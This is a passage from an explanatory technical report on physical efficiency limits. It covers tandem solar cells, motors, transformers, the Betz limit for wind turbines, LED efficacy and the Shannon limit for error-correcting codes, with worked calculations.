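A manufacturer that keeps to ordinary silicon cells can therefore raise the output of its best cell by only 4%. This figure depends slightly on how the cell is measured. The 28.1% cell in the standard efficiency tables had its edges masked during the test, pv magazine reports, while a different LONGi cell measured over its whole area reached 27.8%, which leaves room for a 6% gain.

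Another single-junction material would raise the limit, but switching has not yet helped much in practice. The gallium arsenide cell of 2012, at 28.8%, is still more efficient than the best silicon cell, but gallium arsenide is expensive. Perovskites, a family of crystals that can be deposited as thin films, have reached 28.0%, but only in a cell of 0.05 square centimetres. The best large module made from perovskite alone, with an area of 0.72 square metres, is 19.3% efficient.

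### How a tandem passes the single-junction limit

A tandem cell, such as LONGi's perovskite on silicon, has a second junction with a wider band gap on top of the first. Silicon wastes about 1.7 eV of a 2.8 eV blue photon, while a perovskite with a 1.7 eV gap wastes only 1.1 eV. Photons between 1.12 and 1.7 eV pass through the perovskite to the silicon, where they free electrons.

The physics behind the Shockley–Queisser limit still applies to each junction in a tandem cell, for the light that reaches it. The 33.7% limit does not apply to the two junctions together, because it is calculated for a single band gap across the whole spectrum.

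A simple calculation shows roughly how much the second junction adds. LONGi's record tandem connects its junctions in series, so the same current flows through both, and the designer must divide the light evenly between them. Each junction then gets half of the 43.3 milliamps that an ideal silicon cell would produce alone. The perovskite could supply about 1.42 volts and the silicon 0.75, for a total of 2.17 volts, nearly three times the voltage of the silicon cell alone. With a fill factor of 0.9, the tandem's efficiency is about 42%, close to the 43% limit that LONGi (2026) gives for this type of cell. The silicon can also use the part of the perovskite's emitted light that reaches it, an effect that *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (2020) includes in its model.

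### From record tandems to products

LONGi's 35.5% cell of July 2026 converts a quarter more sunlight into electricity than the best silicon cell, but a full-size panel has a much smaller advantage. The previous record tandem, at 35.2%, had an area of one square centimetre. A tandem cell of 261 square centimetres reached 34.3%, a module of 0.17 square metres 31.4%, and a module of 1.7 square metres 29.4%. Efficiency therefore falls by 5.8 percentage points from the small cell to the large module, compared with 1.7 points between the silicon cell and module in the same tables. Depositing several thin films evenly over a large area is hard, and flaws that a small sample can avoid will appear in a large one.

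The large modules are improving quickly, though. In January Trinasolar (2026) announced a 3.1-square-metre tandem module with a peak output of 865 watts. By June it had reached 907 watts and an efficiency of 29.2%, according to PV Tech's *SERIS claims record 26.4% efficiency with perovskite-organic tandem solar cell*. LONGi's 29.4% module already matches the limit for an ordinary silicon cell, so no module made from such cells could be more efficient.

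Perovskites also degrade in use, and PV Tech calls stability a key barrier to widespread sales. To get the wide band gap that a top layer needs, researchers mix iodine and bromine into the crystal. Under prolonged light the two can separate into different regions, which lowers the voltage. A Chinese team slowed this separation with an additive in a perovskite-organic tandem cell. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) reports that the cell kept 90% of its efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light.

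That is impressive for a perovskite, but a solar panel has to last much longer. If the lamp was as bright as standard sunlight, 625 hours equal about 130 days of average US weather, while solar installations last about 20 years. A 10% loss would also cancel most of a tandem's gain, taking LONGi's large module from 29.4% to 26.5% efficiency, about level with the best silicon module. The test used a different kind of tandem, so perovskite on silicon may last for more or less time. LONGi gave no lifetime when it announced its record.

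Manufacturers are preparing for tandems but still investing in silicon. In November 2026 the French research institute IPVF and the module maker Voltec Solar opened a pilot line for tandems in which each junction has its own pair of terminals, so the junctions' currents do not have to match. The same month, LONGi converted another factory to silicon cells with back contacts, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

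### More junctions, concentrated light and the thermodynamic maximum

Further junctions raise the limit again, because each one can absorb a narrower band of the spectrum and waste less of it. So does concentrating the light. The usual figures treat the sun as a black body at 6,000 K and assume that every junction has the ideal band gap and loses electrons only by emitting light:

| Number of junctions | Limit in ordinary sunlight | Limit in fully concentrated sunlight |
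|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 41% |
| 2 | 43% | 56% |
| 3 | 49% | 64% |
| Unlimited | 68% | 87% |

Concentrating sunlight can make a solar cell more efficient because the sun occupies only a tiny part of the sky, while the cell emits light in all directions. Mirrors or lenses increase the incoming light without widening the range of directions in which the cell emits. The voltage rises by 0.06 volts for every tenfold increase in intensity. At full concentration, about 46,000-fold, sunlight reaches the cell from every direction and the voltage is 0.28 volts higher. Real systems stay far below that, partly because the cell would overheat. They also have to follow the sun and cannot focus diffuse light from a cloudy sky. Silicon gains less than other materials because the extra electrons and holes increase Auger recombination.

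The best cells of this kind stack compounds related to gallium arsenide, which are expensive to grow. The American company Solar Junction reached an efficiency of 43.5% with three junctions in 2011. In 2022 the Fraunhofer ISE reached 47.6% with four junctions and light concentrated 665 times. The best module without concentration is a small one with three junctions, which reached 34.4%.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the losses within a single junction. One idea is to extract electrons before their surplus energy turns into heat. Experiments with tiny crystals called quantum dots slowed the electrons' cooling a thousandfold, but Nelson and colleagues found that this had very little effect in light as weak as sunlight. Another idea is to convert the spectrum, either by combining two weak photons into one that the cell can absorb or by splitting an energetic photon into two. By 2012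 both had worked in the laboratory but added little current.

With the sun at 6,000 K and the cell at 300 K, Carnot's formula sets a ceiling of 95% on any device that runs on sunlight. The true maximum is slightly lower because the device must itself emit radiation, which carries away energy and entropy. Allowing for this gives the Landsberg limit, where Tc is the temperature of the device and Ts that of the sun:

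1 − (4/3) × (Tc/Ts) + (1/3) × (Tc/Ts)⁴ = 93.3%

Even an unlimited stack of ordinary junctions in fully concentrated light has a maximum efficiency of 87%, because a surface that absorbs light from the sun also emits light back towards it. To get closer to the Landsberg limit of 93.3%, a device would have to absorb light from one direction and emit it in another, so that another cell could use the emitted light. The record silicon cell has a gain factor of 3.3 relative to the Landsberg limit.

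## Electric motors, transformers, wind turbines and LED lamps

Electric motors and transformers have a theoretical efficiency limit of 100%. A motor turns electricity into mechanical work, and a transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Because neither electricity nor work carries entropy, the second law of thermodynamics does not require these devices to give off waste heat, though it does require heat engines to. The best large motors and transformers lose less than 1% of the energy. A wind turbine can capture at most about 59% of the energy in the wind, and the limit for a lamp depends on how well the human eye sees different colours.

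### Motors

Current in the copper windings of a motor's fixed part, the stator, creates a rotating magnetic field that pulls the turning part, the rotor, around with it. Both parts have iron cores, which strengthen the field. *The role of end-use energy conversion efficiency as a climate mitigation tool* (Paoli, 2019) describes how motors lose energy. The current heats the stator windings in proportion to the square of the current. In an induction motor, the most common type, the field also drives a current through the rotor, heating it too. The iron loses energy each time its magnetism reverses, and also through eddy currents, which are small circular currents that the changing field creates inside the metal. Friction in the bearings and the cooling fan causes further losses. Most of the remaining loss comes from unwanted currents and fields around the gap between stator and rotor.

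Engineers know ways to reduce each of these losses. Thicker copper has less resistance, and a rotor with permanent magnets needs no current of its own. Building the core from thin insulated sheets restricts the eddy currents. Silicon steel sheets can be as thin as 0.35 millimetres, while amorphous metal, an alloy without a regular crystal structure, has an effective thickness of 0.025 millimetres. One team that Paoli cites halved the loss in the iron by switching to amorphous metal.

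The most efficient motor on record, a 56-megawatt machine that ABB built for a steel plant in India, reached 99.13% efficiency in tests in 2025. ABB's previous record, set eight years earlier, was 99.05%, so the share of energy lost fell by only about 8% in that time. Motors of this kind are typically 98.2 to 98.5% efficient.

ABB estimates that the motor will save 61 gigawatt-hours, worth $5.9 million, over 25 years compared with its standard 98.64%-efficient design. The estimate holds only if the motor runs at full power almost continuously, which is plausible because it drives a plant that separates air into oxygen and nitrogen. The savings repay the extra cost in just over three months, which implies that the better design cost only about $60,000 more. Halving the remaining loss would save a further 54 gigawatt-hours, or about $5.2 million at the same electricity price, even though the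 motor would use only 0.44% less electricity.

Small motors have much more room to improve. Paoli puts ordinary stationary motors at 80 to 94% efficiency. The larger ones are at the top of the range because they contain more copper and iron per kilowatt.

| Motor | Efficiency | Efficiency with half the loss | Electricity saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ordinary motor | 80% | 90% | 11% |
| Larger ordinary motor | 94% | 97% | 3.1% |
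| ABB's record motor | 99.13% | 99.57% | 0.44% |

Paoli estimates that engineers could technically raise the ordinary range of motor efficiency to between 91.6 and 98.2%, which would halve the losses of even the smallest motors. He calculated that the United Kingdom would use 25% less energy if its motors, engines, boilers, lamps and other conversion devices all reached their technical limits. Existing technology could save 15%.

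### Transformers

A transformer has two windings around a shared iron core. Alternating current in one winding magnetises the core back and forth, which produces a voltage in the other. The ratio of turns in the two windings sets the ratio of their voltages. A transformer has no rotor, so nearly all the loss occurs in the windings and the core.

These two losses behave differently. The core loses energy at a steady rate whenever the transformer is connected, even if nobody is using any power. The loss in the windings grows with the square of the load. If P₀ is the core loss and Pw is the winding loss at full load, then at a fraction x of full load the transformer loses

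P₀ + x²Pw

Efficiency is highest at the load where the two terms are equal. A designer can choose that load by changing the amounts of copper and iron, but cannot make one transformer equally efficient at every load.

A 100-kilovolt-ampere transformer that just meets the coming US standard of 99.02% efficiency loses about 350 watts while delivering 35 kilowatts, the 35% load at which regulators test this type. If the core and windings each account for half of that loss, the core wastes 175 watts day and night. At full load, the winding loss is eight times as high, and the transformer loses about 1.6% of the power. Halving both losses would save 175 watts at the test load, or 49 megawatt-hours over an average life of 32 years, worth about $4,700 at the electricity price in ABB's example.

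Some very efficient transformers already have amorphous metal cores, according to Paoli. If such a core cut the steady loss in this example by 60%, the transformer's efficiency would rise to 99.3%. But amorphous metal cannot carry as strong a magnetic field as silicon steel, so the core has to be larger. The biggest transformers, at power stations and main substations, are more than 99.5% efficient.

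### The Betz limit on wind turbines

A wind turbine's power coefficient is its power output divided by the power that undisturbed wind would carry through the circle its blades sweep. In 1920 the German physicist Albert Betz calculated the highest possible value by treating the rotor as a thin, porous disc that slows the air evenly.

Suppose the wind approaches at speed v and has slowed by a fraction a when it reaches the disc, so that it passes through at v(1 − a). Far behind the disc its speed is v₂. Each kilogram of air loses momentum v − v₂ and energy ½(v² − v₂²). The power the disc extracts is the force on it multiplied by the speed of the air passing through, so

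½(v² − v₂²) = (v − v₂) × v(1 − a)

Dividing both sides by v − v₂ shows that the speed at the disc is the average of v and v₂. The air therefore slows by equal amounts before and after the disc, and leaves at v(1 − 2a).

If the air has density ρ and the disc has area A, a mass of ρAv(1 − a) passes through each second. Multiplying this by the energy that each kilogram loses gives

power = ½ρAv³ × 4a(1 − a)²

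The wind's power is ½ρAv³, so the power coefficient is 4a(1 − a)². Its derivative, 4(1 − a)(1 − 3a), is zero at a = 1/3, where the coefficient reaches its maximum of 16/27, or 59.3%.

At that point the air leaves at a third of its original speed, so it has lost eight-ninths of its kinetic energy. But the disc obstructs the flow, and a third of the air that would have crossed its area goes around it instead. The disc therefore extracts eight-ninths of the energy in two-thirds of the air, which is 16/27 of the total. Slowing the air more would take more energy from each kilogram, but less air would pass through.

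*Modeling and control of modern wind turbine systems* (2017) says that the limit holds whatever technology the turbine uses. But the limit assumes that the flow is steady and does not swirl, that the wake does not mix with the surrounding air, and that the pressure far behind the rotor returns to normal. Liew, Heck and Howland (2024), in *Unified Momentum Model for Rotor Aerodynamics Across Operating Regimes*, dropped the assumption about pressure and got a maximum of 0.5984 at a = 0.345. Bastankhah, Hydon and colleagues (2025), in *Generalised actuator disk theory*, added turbulent mixing, which also raises the maximum slightly. Mixing helps the air behind the rotor recover from a lower pressure, so the pressure drop across the rotor can be larger and the air pushes harder on it.

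Both corrections are about 1% or less. *Theoretical framework to surpass the Betz limit using unsteady fluid mechanics* (2019) calculates a much larger one, with a coefficient of 93.8% for a rotor in a suitably fluctuating flow, but notes that real wind may not be able to produce the necessary fluctuations.

CalcBee's *Betz Limit Calculator* lists peak power coefficients of 0.44 to 0.50 for large modern wind turbines, or roughly 75 to 85% of the Betz limit. These are round figures for the whole class, not measurements of a particular turbine. Reaching the limit would raise the peak coefficient by a factor of 1.19 to 1.35. Small household turbines reach only 0.30 to 0.42.

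Part of the gap comes from losses in the generator and any gearbox, which count because UL Renewables' *Coefficient of Power* defines the coefficient by electrical output. If these losses are 7%, a turbine with an electrical coefficient of 0.50 has a rotor coefficient of 0.54, or 91% of the Betz limit. Most of the remaining gap comes from drag on the blades, swirl in the wake and air slipping around the blade tips. A real rotor has only a few blades, so it cannot slow the air as evenly as Betz's disc.

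Turbines also lose power when they do not face the wind squarely. Liew and colleagues say this happens continuously, because the mechanism that turns the turbine towards the wind reacts slowly and wind direction is hard to measure. An error of 10 degrees reduces power by 4.5% according to the usual textbook formula, although simulations show a smaller loss.

### Why turbines kept growing

Because the power coefficient is nearly fixed, the power a turbine captures depends mainly on the area of its rotor and the speed of the wind. Area grows with the square of the diameter. In a wind of 10 metres per second, a rotor 120 metres across with a coefficient of 0.48 captures about 3.3 megawatts, and one twice as wide captures 13.3 megawatts. Raising the smaller rotor's coefficient to the Betz limit would increase its power to only 4.1 megawatts.

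A larger turbine also stands on a taller tower, where the wind is faster. By a common rule of thumb, wind speed increases with the seventh root of height, so doubling the height raises the speed by about 10%. Because the power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed, this raises the power by about 35%. Larger turbines also helped reduce the cost of wind power.

Wind farms can also be improved as a whole, because turbines produce less power in the slow, turbulent wakes of their neighbours. Researchers have studied turning the upwind turbines slightly away from the wind to push their wakes aside. Those turbines lose some power, but the farm as a whole can produce more. Betz's calculation covers only a single rotor, so it can't be used to work out how much a farm could gain this way.

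### Lumens and white light

An LED, or light-emitting diode, works like a solar cell in reverse. A voltage pushes electrons and holes into a semiconductor, and when an electron drops into a hole it can emit a photon. Engineers usually rate a lamp in lumens per watt of electricity. Lumens measure how bright light looks, so a watt of green light provides more lumens than a watt of red, and infrared provides none.

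The eye is most sensitive in daylight to green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres. A watt of this light is 683 lumens by definition. SPIE's *Luminous Efficacy* explains that since 1979 the international definition of the candela, the unit of brightness in a given direction, has fixed the value at the frequency of that green light. For any other light, the calculation is

lumens per watt of light = 683 × ∫ V(λ) S(λ) dλ

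Here S(λ) is the share of the light's power at wavelength λ, and V(λ) is the eye's sensitivity, which is 1 at 555 nanometres and falls towards zero in the deep red and violet. A watt of 633-nanometre red light from a helium-neon laser is only 160 lumens.

White light needs red and blue as well as green, so its limit is lower than green light's. In *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, Murphy (2013) started with the spectrum of a body as hot as the sun's surface, which gives 93 lumens per watt because most of the energy is invisible. Removing everything outside 400 to 700 nanometres raises the figure to 251. Removing more of the deep red and violet raises it further, but colours gradually look less natural.

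Lighting engineers measure this effect with the colour rendering index, which compares how standard coloured samples look under the lamp and under a reference light. A score of 100 means no difference. Murphy found that sun-like light could reach 310 lumens per watt with an index of about 94, and warmer light nearly 370 with an index of 87. A spectrum shaped much like the eye's sensitivity gave 488 lumens per watt, but the light was plainly green and its index was 24.

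A few narrow bands of colour can give more lumens per watt than a continuous spectrum. Murphy cites a calculation in which four wavelengths gave 408 lumens per watt with a colour rendering index above 90, though small errors in their relative strengths spoiled the colours. The US Department of Energy's *2022 Solid-State Lighting* (2022) uses 414 lumens per watt as the limit for a lossless lamp with reasonable colour, and Paoli takes reasonable colour to mean an index of 80. The limit therefore depends partly on how good the colours must be.

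### How close LED lamps are

Most white LEDs consist of a blue LED and a phosphor, a material that absorbs some of the blue light and gives off yellow and red. Even a perfect phosphor loses 21% of the energy as heat when it converts a blue photon of 450 nanometres into a yellow one of 570 nanometres. The Department of Energy expects LEDs of this type to reach about 250 lumens per watt in practice at the department's standard test current.

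| White light source | Lumens per watt | Gain factor to 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulb | 15 | 28 |
| Ordinary LED bulb on sale around 2020 | 81 | 5.1 |
| Best commercial LED components, 2020 | 210 | 2.0 |
| Street light announced in 2025 | 250.5 | 1.7 |
| Laboratory LED announced by Cree in 2014 | 303 | 1.4 |

The street light's figure may not be comparable with the others. LightNOW (2025) notes that the light's maker, EXC, did not make clear whether the figure covered only the LED chips or also the lenses and electronics, and that chips perform better cold in a laboratory than in a warm fitting. Household bulbs have improved since 2020, and the lighting company Signify has sold some rated at 210 lumens per watt since 2021.

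A finished bulb is less efficient than the LEDs inside it. The Department of Energy calculated in 2022 that a bulb with LEDs of 210 lumens per watt could deliver 133 lumens per watt. Heat reduces the LEDs' output to 86%, the electronics pass on 84% of the power they receive, and 88% of the light gets out. The ordinary bulb in the table is even less efficient because manufacturers save money by using fewer LEDs and running each at a higher current.

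As with gas turbines, some forecasts of the practical ceiling for LEDs were too low. Paoli collected estimates from 2007 to 2010 that range from 150 to 280 lumens per watt, and Cree's laboratory LED exceeded them all. Some of those forecasts allowed for what customers would pay. Paoli estimates that the technical limit for a complete lamp is 284 to 350 lumens per watt.

### Droop and the green gap

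LEDs become less efficient as the current through each square centimetre rises, an effect called droop. A common model gives the share of electrons that emit light inside the chip as

Bn² / (An + Bn² + Cn³)

where n is the density of electrons, assumed equal to that of holes. The term with A is recombination at crystal defects, and the one with B is light emission. The term with C is Auger recombination, which also limits silicon solar cells and produces heat instead of light.

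If A, B and C are constant, efficiency peaks at n = √(A/C), the density above which Auger recombination wastes more electrons than defects do. Growing a purer crystal lowers A, which raises the peak but does little for an LED running at high current. The simple remedy is to spread the current over more LEDs, which costs more.

Green LEDs are a harder problem. The best ones in the green and yellow range emit fewer than 30 photons for every 100 electrons, compared with about 80 for blue, according to *On Apparent Absence of Green Gap in InGaN/GaN Quantum Disks and Wells* (2025). This "green gap" is the main obstacle to making white light by mixing red, green, blue and amber LEDs, which would avoid the loss in the phosphor. The Department of Energy thinks such lamps could reach 330 lumens per watt, but in 2020 they reached only 138. LightNOW (2015) reported that amber LEDs turned about 8% of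 their electricity into light, compared with 22% for green and 55 to 60% for blue.

Blue and green LEDs both use indium gallium nitride, with more indium in the green ones. The extra indium strains the crystal, and built-in electric fields pull electrons and holes apart, so they meet less often. *Impact of Quantum Well Thickness on Efficiency Loss in InGaN/GaN LEDs* (2025) attributes the green gap, the lower efficiency of green LEDs, mainly to Auger recombination in commercial-quality LEDs and finds that defects contribute little.

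In *Localization Contrast As a Fundamental Limit of Radiative Quantum Efficiency*, Apelian, Tak and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the random placement of indium atoms. They simulated blocks of 864 atoms and found that holes gather where indium is plentiful while electrons remain spread out. In the green-emitting alloy, which contains 22% indium, this cut the strength of light emission by 46% compared with pure gallium nitride. The disorder also relaxed a momentum rule that suppresses Auger recombination in a regular crystal, and that process became more than 10,000 times stronger.

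Apelian and colleagues conclude that the green gap is more fundamental than an engineering obstacle. But the huge increase in Auger recombination is relative to pure gallium nitride, and blue LEDs, which contain about 16% indium, still work very well. The calculation covers only this alloy, so it supports a limit on one design, which another material might exceed. Growing the crystal differently may also help. *On Apparent Absence of Green Gap* describes nearly defect-free structures, grown in a vacuum from beams of atoms, whose efficiency peaks in the green, though this does not necessarily mean they are as efficient as the best blue LEDs.

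### An LED above 100% efficiency

*Thermoelectrically Pumped Light-Emitting Diodes Operating above Unity Efficiency* (Santhanam, Gray and Ram, 2012) reports an LED that gave out more than twice as much power in light as it took in as electricity. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied it with 29.9 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and detected 69 picowatts of infrared light, an efficiency of 231%. The extra energy was heat from the LED and its surroundings.

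The voltage was only 70 microvolts, so the electrical supply gave each electron 0.00007 electronvolts. A photon from this LED carries about 0.51 electronvolts, roughly 7,300 times as much, and vibrations of the hot crystal supplied the difference. Only about 3 electrons in 10,000 produced a photon that escaped, but the light still carried about 2.2 times the electrical energy supplied (7,300 × 0.0003). The LED worked as a heat pump, which can deliver more heat than the electricity it uses. This does not break the second law, because the light carries entropy away.

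The researchers heated the LED to 135 °C so that more electrons would have enough thermal energy. At that temperature it already emitted about 40 nanowatts of infrared light, nearly 600 times the signal they wanted to measure. They switched the voltage on and off a thousand times a second and picked out the part of the light that changed in step with it.

The effect is useless for lighting because it occurs only when the LED is extremely dim. At such low voltages, the light is proportional to the voltage, while the electrical power is proportional to its square. Halving the voltage doubles the efficiency but halves the light. It would take about 14 billion of these LEDs to emit one watt, and the light would be invisible. Visible light needs a wider band gap, which far fewer electrons can cross with the help of heat. Santhanam and colleagues estimated that even gallium arsenide, whose band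 gap is still too narrow for visible light, would emit about 15 orders of magnitude less power in this way at room temperature.

At the brightness a lamp needs, heat could supply only a little of the light's energy. Paoli cites a theoretical limit of 105% for turning electricity into light under those conditions. That would raise the output of a lossless white lamp from 414 to about 435 lumens per watt.

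## Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair the errors that noise causes. Mobile phones, Wi-Fi and satellites use such codes. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy link has a capacity, the highest rate at which data can get through with errors as rare as the user likes. The best codes for very long blocks of data need less than 1% more signal power than this limit requires. Short blocks have a stricter limit, and some short codes come just as close to it, but they take much more computation to decode.

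### Redundancy and capacity

Suppose a channel, such as a radio link, flips 11% of the bits at random. The simplest remedy is to send every bit three times and have the receiver take the majority value. This reduces the error rate to 3.4%, but the code rate, the share of transmitted bits that carry data, falls to 1/3. With five copies, the error rate falls to 1.1% and the code rate to 1/5.

Other codes use their extra bits better. The Hamming code, which Shannon mentioned in his 1948 paper, adds three check bits to every four data bits, for a rate of 4/7. Each check bit makes the number of ones in a different group of bits even. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one.

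Repetition suggests that near-perfect reliability requires a rate near zero, but Shannon proved that it does not. At any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as desired if its blocks are long enough. Above capacity, no code can. This is a limit on the task, since it holds for every code and every method of decoding. (The same paper also set a limit on data compression.) For a channel that flips a fraction p of the bits, the capacity is

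1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.11 this comes to 0.50, so sending two bits for every bit of data is just enough in principle.

For a radio signal in random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. A 1-megahertz channel with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry 4 million bits per second.

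The formula also gives a minimum energy for each bit. Let N₀ be the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth, so that N = N₀B. Sending R bits per second with energy Eb per bit takes a signal power of R × Eb. If η is the number of bits per second for each hertz, R/B, then staying below capacity requires

Eb/N₀ > (2^η − 1)/η

The minimum is 1.5 (1.76 dB) at η = 2 and 1 (0 dB) at η = 1. Using more bandwidth for the same data lowers η and saves energy, but with diminishing returns. As η approaches zero, 2^η − 1 approaches η ln 2, so the ratio never falls below ln 2, which is 0.693 (−1.59 dB).

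According to Costello and Forney's *Channel Coding* (2006), a transmitter that uses no code needs a signal-to-noise ratio per bit of 9.6 dB to keep errors to one bit in 100,000. The Shannon limit is −1.6 dB, so a code could save at most 11.2 dB, a factor of 13 in energy.

### Why random codes were not enough

Shannon showed that codes chosen at random reach capacity on average, so good codes must exist, but he did not construct one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Capacity-approaching codes* gives the argument for a channel that erases bits instead of flipping them.

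Suppose a code has blocks of 1,000 bits that carry 500 bits of data. It needs 2^500 codewords, one for each possible message, and the designer picks them by tossing coins. If the channel erases 40% of the bits, about 600 arrive. A wrong codeword matches all 600 with probability 2^−600. There are about 2^500 wrong codewords, so the chance that any of them matches is at most about 2^−100. Longer blocks make the chance smaller, as long as more bits arrive than the message contains. The capacity of this channel is therefore 0.6 bits of data per transmitted bit.

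Decoding is the difficult part. A receiver that compares the signal with each of the 2^500 codewords has to make about 3 × 10^150 comparisons. Receivers can fill in erased bits faster if the code is defined by linear equations, but nobody knows a fast way to correct flipped bits in a random code.

For several decades researchers mostly designed codes with algebra, trying to maximise the minimum distance, which is the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. Three classic short codes saved only 0.9 to 2.3 dB, partly because their decoders first rounded each received signal to 0 or 1. This rounding discarded information about how reliable the signal was and lost 2 to 3 dB. Many engineers came to believe that practical codes could not exceed the cutoff rate, which is well below capacity.

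### Turbo codes

That belief proved wrong in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and a colleague presented turbo codes. The transmitter uses a simple code to compute check bits from the data, then shuffles the data bits and computes a second set. It sends the data with both sets of check bits. The receiver has a decoder for each set. The first decoder estimates how likely each data bit is to be a 1. The second starts from those estimates to make its own, then sends them back to the first. Each decoder passes on only the information it has added, so that the other does not count the same evidence twice. The estimates usually settle after 10 to 20 rounds. The name refers to turbocharged engines, which also feed their exhaust back.

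The original turbo code, with a rate of 1/2 and 65,536 data bits per block, came within 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit at an error rate of one bit in 100,000. This means it needed 17% more power than the minimum. NASA's standard code of the time was about as complex to decode but needed about 1.6 dB more power than the turbo code.

Turbo codes have a weakness called the error floor. Some of their codewords differ in only a few positions, so beyond a certain point extra signal power reduces the error rate only slowly.

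### Low-density parity-check codes

Robert Gallager had invented a better family of codes, called low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in his 1961 doctoral thesis. They were too complex for the electronics of the time, and researchers largely ignored them until the mid-1990s.

An LDPC code consists of many checks, each requiring a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Engineers draw the code as a graph, with a line from each check to every bit it covers. The graph is sparse because the number of lines grows only in proportion to the block length, so decoding takes a manageable number of steps even for very long blocks.

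The receiver decodes by passing messages along these lines. Take a code in which every bit belongs to three checks and every check covers six bits, which gives a rate of 1/2, and suppose the channel erases 40% of the bits. A check can restore a missing bit if its other five bits are known. Let x be the probability that a message from a bit to a check is still "unknown". That message draws on the channel and on the bit's other two checks, so after each round

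new x = 0.4 × (1 − (1 − x)⁵)²

x starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.340, 0.306 and 0.282 in the first three rounds. It then falls more slowly for a while before speeding up, and after 17 rounds it is about one in a million. If the channel erases 45% of the bits, decoding stalls with x at about 0.35. Decoding succeeds when the channel erases less than 42.9% of the bits, while the Shannon limit for a code of this rate is 50%.

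This calculation is the simplest case of density evolution, which predicts how well a very long code will work without simulating it. When noise distorts bits instead of erasing them, the messages are probabilities, and the designer has to track their whole distribution from round to round. *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) extended the method to a broad class of channels and proved that almost all long codes of a given type perform close to the average for that type. A designer can therefore choose the type by calculation and then draw the connections at random.

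Gallager's codes put every bit in the same number of checks, and turbo codes slightly outperform them. With blocks of 10,000 bits, Richardson and Urbanke give the energy needed per bit as about 1.4 dB for an LDPC code of this kind and 0.8 dB for a comparable turbo code. In the 1990s Michael Luby and colleagues found that irregular codes, in which some bits belong to more checks than others, do better. The receiver tends to recover the bits in many checks early, and these then help it recover the rest. One irregular code of rate 1/2 can correct erasures of up to 49.55% of its bits, compared with 42.9% for the regular code.

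Getting closer to the limit requires more decoding work. A proof from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that, on the erasure channel, the slow stretch in the middle of decoding must become slower as a code approaches capacity, so the receiver needs more rounds. The code's graph must also contain loops, although message passing is exact only on a graph without them. In *On Universal Properties of Capacity-Approaching LDPC Ensembles*, Sason (2007) notes that codes with loop-free graphs perform poorly even with a perfect decoder, and derives bounds relating the graph's complexity to the remaining gap to capacity.

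### Within 1% of the limit

The closest approach came from Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001), in *On the design of low-density parity-check codes within 0.0045 dB*. They used density evolution to optimise irregular codes of rate 1/2 and reported two results:

| Result | Distance from the limit | Extra power |
|---|---|---|
| Computed threshold of the best code | 0.0045 dB | 0.10% |
| Simulation of a somewhat simpler code | 0.04 dB | 0.93% |

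The threshold assumes infinitely long blocks and unlimited decoding rounds, so no real link could reach it. Some bits in the code with this threshold belong to 8,000 checks, while no bit in the simulated code belongs to more than 200. Chung and colleagues simulated blocks of 10 million bits and measured the gap to the Shannon limit at an error rate of one in a million bits. A link that sends 10 million bits per second would take one second to deliver such a block.

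Both distances are from the limit for transmitters that use only two signal levels. A transmitter free to use any signal level could work with 0.187 dB less power at this rate. The simulated code is about 0.23 dB from that lower limit, so it needs 5% more power.

### Polar codes and mobile standards

In 2009 Erdal Arıkan introduced polar codes and proved that they reach capacity on any symmetric channel with two inputs. As of 2006, researchers had proved this for LDPC codes only on the erasure channel.

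Polar codes turn many identical channels into some that are nearly perfect and others that are nearly useless. To combine two channels, the transmitter sends the sum of two bits over one, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and the second bit alone over the other. The receiver can recover the first bit only if both transmissions arrive. Once it knows the first bit, it can recover the second from either transmission. If each channel erases half of what it carries, the first bit is lost 75% of the time and the second only 25%. Repeating the step on pairs of new channels with the same loss rate gives loss rates of 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many steps, nearly all the channels have loss rates close to 0 or 1, and the share of good ones equals the capacity. The transmitter puts data on the good channels and fixed zeros on the rest.

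Polar codes need longer blocks than LDPC codes to get equally close to capacity. But *Long Polar vs. LDPC Codes under Complexity-Constrained Decoding* (2025) found that long codes of both kinds perform similarly when the decoder's computation is limited.

Mobile networks have adopted each of these inventions in turn. Rowshan, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Channel Coding Toward 6G*, list turbo codes in the third and fourth generations of mobile standards, and LDPC and polar codes in the fifth. 5G uses LDPC codes for data and polar codes for short control messages. Progress has since slowed. The basic design agreed so far for 6G reuses 5G's channel coding, according to Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*

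### The penalty for short blocks

A remote-controlled machine cannot wait for a block of 10 million bits. Short blocks have a lower limit than capacity because the noise averages out less. If a channel flips 11% of bits, a 500-bit block contains 55 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 7. To fail in only one block in 1,000, a code has to correct about 77 errors, or 15% of the bits. At that error rate, the channel's capacity would be about 0.38 instead of 0.50.

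Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, made this precise. For blocks of n bits and a probability ε that a block fails, the highest possible rate is approximately

R ≈ C − √(V/n) Q⁻¹(ε) + log₂(n)/2n

V is the channel's dispersion, which measures how much the noise varies from block to block. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε. *Coding in the Finite-Blocklength Regime* (2015) notes that in 1959 Shannon had found the formula without its last term for a channel with Gaussian noise.

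For a channel that flips a fraction p of the bits,

V = p(1 − p) × (log₂((1 − p)/p))²

With p = 0.11, V is 0.891. For ε = 10⁻³, Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09, so a 500-bit block has a limit of

R ≈ 0.500 − √(0.891/500) × 3.09 + log₂(500)/1,000 = 0.379

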